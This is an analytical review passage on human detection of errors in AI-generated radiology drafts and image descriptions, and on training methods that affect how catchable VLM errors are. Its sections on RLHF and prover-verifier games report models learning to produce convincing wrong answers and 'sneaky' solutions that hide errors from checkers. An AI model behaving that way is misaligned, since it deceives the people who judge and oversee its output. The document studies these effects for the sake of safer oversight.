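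The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether true or invented, but where a finding had been omitted, the reader saw only ordinary template text. The comparison template described everything as normal, so it omitted every abnormality on the scan. Starting from such a template is standard practice, so radiologists have long experience of adding findings to a text that lacks them, and less experience of correcting a text that already contains most of them.

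The median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft. An independent radiologist then counted clinically significant errors in the signed reports and found an average of 0.38 per report with the template (about 11 errors in 29 reports) and 0.27 with the draft (about 8 in 30).

Acosta and colleagues don't report how many planted errors survived. If the flawed drafts were evenly spread, about 15 of the 30 drafted reports began with errors, with 15 to 45 errors in total. Between none and all of the eight remaining errors might have been planted, so the survival rate for significant errors could be anywhere from zero to about half. The count would not include minor errors.

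The comparison between the two workflows is also too small to be reassuring. If the errors occurred independently, the 95% interval for the ratio of the error rate with drafts to the rate without them runs from about 0.3 to 1.7, so drafts might have prevented most significant errors or increased them by 70%. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a company that develops radiology AI. The team describes the study as a pilot and calls for a larger trial with real AI drafts.

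Larger studies have used real drafts, without planted errors. In a 2025 experiment led by Eun Kyoung Hong, five radiologists interpreted 758 chest X-rays with and without drafts from a generative model. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* reports that the drafts saved an average of 14 seconds per image and increased sensitivity for certain findings. Average sensitivity can rise even when radiologists accept some of the drafts' errors, as it would if good drafts helped them notice ten findings and bad ones led them to overlook four.

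A second study led by Hong suggests that radiologists' willingness to accept drafts can change quickly. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes results from five radiologists and 756 chest X-rays, in which acceptance of the drafts rose from 54.6% to 60.2% and reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) reports that acceptance rose over the course of the trial. The radiologists may have learned which oddities in the model's wording were harmless, or they may have started to check less strictly. Either change would save time, but less strict checking would also let more errors through.

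Huang and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence from ordinary clinical work. They compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using a model's drafts and the same number that those radiologists had reported before they started using the model. Average documentation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. A control group of radiologists who didn't use the model showed no change.

Other radiologists reviewed 400 reports that had started as drafts and 400 that had not, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in overall accuracy, omissions or extraneous content. This is encouraging, but a sample of that size can reliably detect only a large change. If 10% of reports without drafts contained an error, 400 reports of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%. The same chance of detecting a rise to 12% would require more than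 3,800 of each.

Reviewers also disagree about what is wrong with a report, which makes small differences harder to find. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed each report. Of the 369 corrections to AI-generated reports, 295 were each made by only one radiologist. The radiologists agreed slightly less on corrections to the original human reports. A researcher who relies on one reviewer will therefore count a rather different number of surviving errors than one who requires two to agree.

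Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, which are notes that correct a signed report. There were 17 with drafts and 16 without, among nearly 12,000 reports in each group. But someone writes an addendum only after noticing an error, so the count excludes any fabrication that the radiologist accepted and nobody questioned. The study was also not randomised, and radiologists may have chosen the draft template more often for X-rays where it looked useful.

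| | Radiologists and scans | Errors in the drafts | Change in time per scan | Accuracy of the final reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acosta and colleagues | 3 readers, 20 CT scans | 1–3 planted in half the drafts | 573 to 435 s (median) | No significant difference |
| Hong's first study, as reported by AuntMinnie | 5 radiologists, 758 chest X-rays | The model's own | 14 s less (mean) | Higher sensitivity for certain findings |
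| Huang and colleagues | Clinical practice, 11,980 drafted reports | The model's own | 189.2 to 159.8 s (mean) | No significant difference in 800 reviewed reports |

Drafts probably save time, although the savings vary between people, and one of Acosta and colleagues' three readers took longer on average with drafts. None of these studies suggests that drafts increased errors overall, but none was large enough to rule out a modest increase. Average accuracy also doesn't show how often a radiologist signed a particular false sentence. The prevalence effect may make the rare errors in a good model's drafts easier to miss than errors planted in half of the drafts.

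### Reading the image or the draft first

Radiologists who read the scan before the draft have their own findings to compare with the text. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported that they had missed nothing in their initial manual review. They also reported that AI assistance halved the time to review a CT scan and write its report, from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes. If they reviewed each scan as carefully as they would without AI, most of the saving must have come from writing. But these are the radiologists' own accounts, and radiologists usually don't know when they have missed a finding.

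People who form their own opinion first can still be swayed by a machine's suggestion. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) made an estimate from a tissue image, saw an AI estimate and then gave a final answer. The AI estimate influenced that answer nearly as much as their own first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. This influence isn't always a mistake, because averaging two estimates is sensible if both are about equally good. But it means that reading the scan first only partly protects against error when the AI is wrong.

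People can also change their minds for different reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents rated mammograms before and after seeing AI output. Some changed a rating because the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason. Unlike a change prompted by an overlooked finding, a change based on trust may not involve another look at the image.

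Eye tracking shows how a prefilled report changes the reading of the scan. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, had six residents and two medical students report on 35 chest X-rays in three ways: in free text, with an empty template, and with a template that an image classifier had already filled in. The classifier selected grades for a fixed list of findings, which makes this simpler than editing a VLM's prose. Accuracy is agreement with six expert radiologists, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

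| | Free text | Empty template | Prefilled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices: gaze time on the X-ray | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 8.8 s |
| More experienced readers: gaze time on the X-ray | 8.1 s | 6.1 s | 6.5 s |
| Novices: accuracy | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| More experienced readers: accuracy | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Novices spent much less time looking at the X-ray when the template was prefilled, yet became more accurate. This would happen if they mostly copied a good model. However, much of the drop in gaze time appeared with the empty template, which contained no AI suggestions, and the further drop with the prefilled template was not statistically significant. Practice may also have contributed, because every reader used the three methods in the same order and saw the same X-rays each time.

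The classifier's own accuracy was 0.81, but its prefilled template fell to 0.71 after the readers edited it. On balance their edits made the template worse, though the average doesn't show how many of the classifier's errors they corrected. Khoobi and colleagues had told the readers that the model was a work in progress, and six of the eight reported low trust in it.

Both templates also drew readers' attention to the areas they covered. Readers looked less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the heart and lungs. An AI draft could have a similar effect if radiologists check the regions it mentions and spend less time on the rest, where an omitted finding is likely to be.

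The mammography experiment gives some indication of how readers miss a cancer that the tool omits. When the tool failed to mark a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 without the tool. That difference is small compared with the fall in the share of cancers they found. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it, or failed to recognise it, like the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla.

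### Whether experience protects against errors

Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that an AI product had suggested a category for each mammogram on a standard scale of suspicion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the supposed product a good reputation. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong:

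| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so their routine accuracy would not have shown who was vulnerable to a wrong one. But each suggestion was a single category, while a written draft contains several specific claims that a radiologist can check individually against the scan.

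Individual habits may matter as much as years of practice. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, showed three radiologists chest X-rays with boxes that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve X-rays had a nodule or mass but no box. One radiologist got eight of these right without the system and only two with it, while the other two did slightly better with it. The same radiologist also followed most of the false boxes on healthy lungs, which the others usually rejected. Three readers are too few to show how common either pattern is.

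Experience seems to matter less when radiologists proofread a report without the scan. Diagnostic Imaging's *Can GPT-4 Improve Accuracy in Radiology Reports?* says that senior radiologists detected 86% of errors in X-ray reports, other qualified radiologists 78% and residents 77%. Proofreading reveals contradictions and wording mistakes, which a fluent AI draft may not contain. Radiologists have to read the image well to reject a plausible but false finding, and residents may get less practice at this if they learn mainly by editing drafts.

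## Training models so that their remaining errors are easier to catch

A radiologist editing a draft, or a blind person comparing nine descriptions, has to deal with whatever errors the model makes. Developers can change those errors through training. Most training rewards a model for right answers or for answers that people approve of, and there is a concern that both kinds of reward leave errors that are harder to catch. Pang and colleagues have tried two remedies for VLMs, but tested only the second with people, in a small study.

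### How training could leave harder errors

Training may simply remove obvious errors faster than subtle ones. For example, if a hypothetical model makes 60 obvious errors, of which people catch 90%, and 40 subtle ones, of which they catch 30%, they catch 66 of the 100 errors and miss 34. If training removes 40 of the obvious errors and 10 of the subtle ones, people catch 27 of the remaining 50. The detection rate falls from 66% to 54%, but the number of missed errors also falls, from 34 to 23.

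Rewarding a model for answers that people approve could increase the number of errors they miss. If raters overlook certain errors, the model gets as much reward for those errors as for right answers, and training makes the errors more common.

### The evidence from text models

The best-known evidence for the approval problem comes from text. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score well on simulated human ratings. The tasks were answering questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer, and writing short programs.

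The researchers then had people judge 250 outputs per task from before the training and 250 from after it. Thirty-five people with experience of reading tasks had three minutes for each answer, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program. For the table, the researchers used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
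|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The faster removal of easy errors can't explain this, because the comparison uses the same questions. The wrong answers had become more convincing. Arguments contained fewer contradictions and more believable invented evidence, and faulty programs passed the tests people wrote for them.

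In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems with this training. The code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, according to GPT-4o. The model that gave the rewards was not given the passages, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chatbot preferences, using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original setup had not improved it. They did not repeat the human study or retrain on the other two rewards. Wen and colleagues told Chandna's group that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't read everything either.

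The human results still show what can happen when neither the model nor the source of its reward can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but they are much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. Something similar could happen with VLMs if raters reward a confident answer about a boat's material when the photograph doesn't show clearly what the boat is made of.

Rewarding correctness instead of approval may avoid some of this, but results on text tasks are mixed. In a further experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model rewarded only for right answers misled people far less often. But Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that rewarding only right answers to school maths problems produced solutions that people with limited time found hard to judge. That reward did not encourage the model to write steps a reader could follow.

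### Removing a direction from the model's activations

The April method by Pang and colleagues changes the model while it is running and needs no further training. It relies on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes an image and text. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers show the model images with short statements, some accurate and some fabricated, and record the activations just after the instruction.
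2. They average the activations for one type of fabrication, obvious or elusive, and separately for the accurate statements.
3. They subtract the accurate average from the fabricated one. The result is a direction, which they scale to length 1 and call r.
4. When the model processes a new item, they remove part of each activation x that lies along r.

The formula for the last step is

x' = x − α r rᵀ x

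Here rᵀx is a number that measures how far x extends along r, and α sets how much of that to remove. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, x = (2, 1), and r = (0.6, 0.8). Then rᵀx is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. With α = 1, x' is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has nothing left along r. With α = 0.9, a tenth of the original amount remains. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

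Each combination of model layer and text position gives a different candidate for r. The researchers chose the candidate that most reduced wrong answers on a separate set of fabricated statements, while limiting how much it could change the model's answers about accurate ones. They chose separately for obvious and elusive fabrications, and used values of α between 0.7 and 0.9.

To test the method, they asked three VLMs whether new statements matched their images. The model could answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain", and the researchers measured the probability it gave to each. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

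| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answers on obvious fabrications | Wrong answers on elusive fabrications | Right answers on accurate statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Obvious | −32.1 | −25.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Elusive | −19.6 | −16.7 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Obvious | −8.1 | −4.8 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Elusive | −17.4 | −15.1 | −1.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Obvious | −35.3 | −26.6 | +1.4 |
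| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Elusive | −17.5 | −19.4 | −3.3 |

Removing either direction reduced wrong answers on both types of fabrication, but removing the direction that matched the type worked better in only three of the six comparisons. For the smaller Qwen model and LLaVA, removing the obvious direction worked better on both types. For the larger Qwen model, removing the elusive direction worked better on both. Pang and colleagues suggest that removing the obvious direction improves basic abilities, which helps weaker models more. They suggest that removing the elusive direction helps with difficult cases, which matter more for stronger models, but three models are too few to test this explanation.

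Some evidence suggests that the directions differ in the intended way. In every model, the elusive direction's effect on elusive fabrications was 85 to 111% as large as its effect on obvious ones, compared with 59 to 78% for the obvious direction. However, the test set had only about 55 elusive statements.

Part of the improvement also came from the models becoming more cautious. In the smaller Qwen model, removing the obvious direction reduced wrong answers on obvious fabrications by 32 points, but right answers rose by only 6 points, while "Uncertain" answers rose by 26. Removing the elusive direction also made all three models slightly worse at accepting accurate statements. In one example, a model without that direction correctly rejected a claim that curtains matched pillows, but also questioned whether the room conveyed a sense of privacy.

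In the two larger models, an intermediate mix of the two directions reduced wrong answers more than either direction alone. Each direction on its own changed scores on two general tests of image understanding by no more than about 2 points.

These scores measure the model's own judgments about statements it was given. Nobody asked people to check descriptions written by a model with a direction removed, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's remaining errors are easier to catch. If the method reduced obvious errors in descriptions more than elusive ones, as the obvious direction did in this test, people might catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

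### A larger penalty for errors that people miss

The November method, DAPO-V, modifies DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model produces several answers to each question and training makes the better ones more likely. Ordinary DAPO treats all wrong answers alike. Pang and colleagues added a penalty that depends on how often people had caught the error in the question.

If a is the share of the five judges who were right about an item, its weight is w = 1 − a. The reward for an answer is then

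R = C − k w (1 − C)

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and k sets the strength of the penalty. A right answer always earns 1 and a wrong one earns −kw. The researchers started with k at 0.5, which gives these rewards for an easy and a difficult item:

| | People usually catch the error (a = 0.8) | People usually miss it (a = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reward for a right answer | 1 | 1 |
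| Reward for a wrong answer | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Difference between right and wrong | 1.1 | 1.4 |

DAPO-V compares each answer with the average for the same question, so only the difference between right and wrong affects what the model learns. At the start, the difficult item has about 27% more influence than the easy one. If k doubled to 1, the difference would be 1.2 for the easy item and 1.8 for the difficult one, giving the difficult item 50% more influence.

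A multiplier adjusts k during training, based on a risk budget that the researchers set first. Risk is the average over items of w times the model's error rate, so it is high when the model often makes errors that people would miss. The multiplier and the penalty rise when a running average of the risk is above the budget, and fall when it is below. A budget of 0.1 gave better results than a budget of zero, under which the penalty never falls.

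DAPO-V doesn't reward a model for making its errors noticeable. On a question about what a boat is made of, the false answer "wood" gets the same penalty as the absurd answer "chocolate". The method can change the mix of errors by reducing mistakes on difficult questions, but it doesn't directly reward sentences that people can check easily.

It did make those mistakes rarer. The table shows the share of elusive items each model answered correctly:

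| Model | Before training | Ordinary DAPO | DAPO-V | Gain over DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.9% | 44.5% | 54.2% | 9.72 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.9% | 58.9% | 64.7% | 5.78 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 32.7% | 56.8% | 65.1% | 8.31 points |

Accuracy on obvious items rose by only 0.3 to 1.4 points over DAPO, so the additional improvement was mostly on elusive items, as the researchers intended. Overall accuracy also rose slightly. But much of the gain may not require the adjustable multiplier. A simpler version with a fixed weight reached 63.8% on elusive items with LLaVA, and for both Qwen models at least one fixed weight gave higher overall accuracy than DAPO-V. The human study did not include the fixed-weight versions.

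### The blinded human study

The three versions of a VLM in the November follow-up experiment were LLaVA before training, after ordinary DAPO and after DAPO-V. Pang and colleagues looked through their descriptions of the same images and chose 100 fabricated sentences from each. The ten participants did not know which version had written a sentence. The table matches their results to the versions:

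| Version of LLaVA | Right answers on elusive items | Fabricated sentences caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.72% | 70.0% | 12.39 s |
| Ordinary DAPO | 56.82% | 60.0% | 13.15 s |
| DAPO-V | 65.13% | 77.2% | 11.84 s |

The first column comes from the separate test of the model, and the other two from the participants. Ordinary training improved the model's answers, but the detection rate for its fabrications fell by 10 points. With DAPO-V, the detection rate was 17.2 points higher than with ordinary training and 7.2 points higher than before any training.

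The paper gives no margins of error. Even if every participant judged every sentence, the comparison would still depend on which 100 sentences represented each version. If some fabrications are obvious and others hard to spot, the share of people who catch a sentence could plausibly vary between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.35. The 95% margin for the difference between two versions would then be about 10 points. DAPO-V's advantage over ordinary DAPO is well above that margin, the fall from 70% to 60% is about equal to it, and the 7-point gain over the untrained version could be chance.

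The way the researchers chose the sentences could also have biased the results. They say that participants didn't know the source of each sentence, but they don't say whether the people choosing the sentences knew it. Someone who did could have unintentionally favoured clearer errors from DAPO-V. The set also leaves out the most elusive errors, because the researchers could choose only errors they had noticed. If ordinary DAPO produced more of those, the study would understate the problem.

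A sentence may also contain more than one error. Participants only had to say whether it matched the image, so two errors gave them two chances to reject it. The paper doesn't report how many errors each sentence contained, and if that number differed between versions, it could have affected the detection rates.

The paper also doesn't report a false-alarm rate, and the study included few accurate sentences from which to calculate one. If the sentences from all three versions were mixed together, participants' general suspicion would have affected them equally and couldn't explain the differences. But if sentences from DAPO-V sounded odder, participants might have rejected more of them whether or not they were true.

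Hypothetical false-alarm rates show how much this could matter. If participants had rejected 20% of accurate sentences from the untrained version, sensitivity (d') for that version would be about 1.37. If they had rejected 40% of accurate sentences from the DAPO-V version, sensitivity would be only about 1.00, despite the higher detection rate. The study's results can't rule out such a drop in sensitivity. A better study would include equal numbers of accurate and fabricated sentences from each version.

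### Whether ordinary reinforcement learning makes errors harder to catch

The human study tested one model, and its results for ordinary DAPO could almost be due to chance. The researchers' tests of all three models offer some further evidence, because the risk score combines each model's errors with human accuracy on the same items. The score is the share of items on which the model is wrong and a typical judge would miss the error. Dividing it by the model's error rate gives the share of its errors that people would miss.

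The calculation below assumes that the test set has the same mix of obvious and elusive items as the whole dataset:

| Model | Version | Errors per 100 items | Errors people would miss | Share people would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Before training | 58.4 | 23.6 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DAPO | 36.0 | 16.9 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DAPO-V | 31.5 | 14.7 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Before training | 45.0 | 19.4 | 57% |
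| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO | 26.7 | 12.4 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO-V | 24.2 | 11.2 | 54% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Before training | 54.7 | 23.2 | 58% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | DAPO | 28.7 | 14.6 | 49% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | DAPO-V | 24.6 | 11.8 | 52% |

In all three models, ordinary training reduced the estimated share of errors that people would catch by about 3 to 9 points, because it corrected more of the mistakes that people notice easily than of those they miss. The estimate relies on people's responses to the original claims, which a model's wrong answers may not repeat. But the human study also found a fall, of 10 points, which is close to the estimate for LLaVA.

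The estimate doesn't explain the high detection rate with DAPO-V. For LLaVA, it predicts a rate 3 points above ordinary DAPO's and below the untrained model's, but the rate among participants was 17 points above DAPO's. DAPO-V may change how a model writes descriptions in ways that short questions don't capture. The choice of sentences could also explain part of the gap.

The results therefore modestly support the claim that rewarding correctness lowers the share of errors people catch, but they don't show that ordinary training makes a model more misleading overall. On the test items, ordinary training cut LLaVA's errors so much that the number people would miss fell by more than a third. The result could be different for free descriptions. On a separate test of how often captions mention absent objects, LLaVA's score fell only from 29.6% to 28.8% after ordinary training. If errors in descriptions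 fell that little while detection dropped from 70% to 60%, people would miss more errors than before. The human study doesn't report how many errors each version made, so we can't tell whether people would miss more or fewer errors in its descriptions after ordinary training.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to commercial VLMs. The three models were small, and the researchers trained them on a few thousand questions chosen because they provoke fabrications. An automatic judge checked each answer against a reference answer, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the reward comes from human approval.

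### Rewarding text that is easy to check

A more direct approach is to reward a model for answers that a weaker checker can judge correctly. Kirchner and colleagues did this with a text model and school maths problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then rewarded a larger model for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be right when the model played a helpful role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. They repeated both steps over several rounds, so the verifier learned from increasingly subtle errors.

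People with limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions as training went on, even though only the small model had checked solutions during training. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky ones, which shows that the same process can produce well-hidden errors when such errors are rewarded.

The helpful model wrote clearer solutions but solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They tried to avoid this loss by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check, without changing the answer. The rewriting model kept almost all of the solver's accuracy (56.9% compared with 57.0%), while their version of the single-model method reached only 22.3%. They did not test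 the rewritten solutions with people.

For a VLM, a rewriting model could split a long description into short claims and point to where in the image each one can be checked. The verifier would need to see the image, because a caption doesn't contain everything needed to check it, as a maths solution does. It would also need to miss roughly the same things that people miss. A small VLM that often accepts "wooden" might be a reasonable stand-in for a hurried person, but researchers would have to confirm that with human judgments before using it for training.
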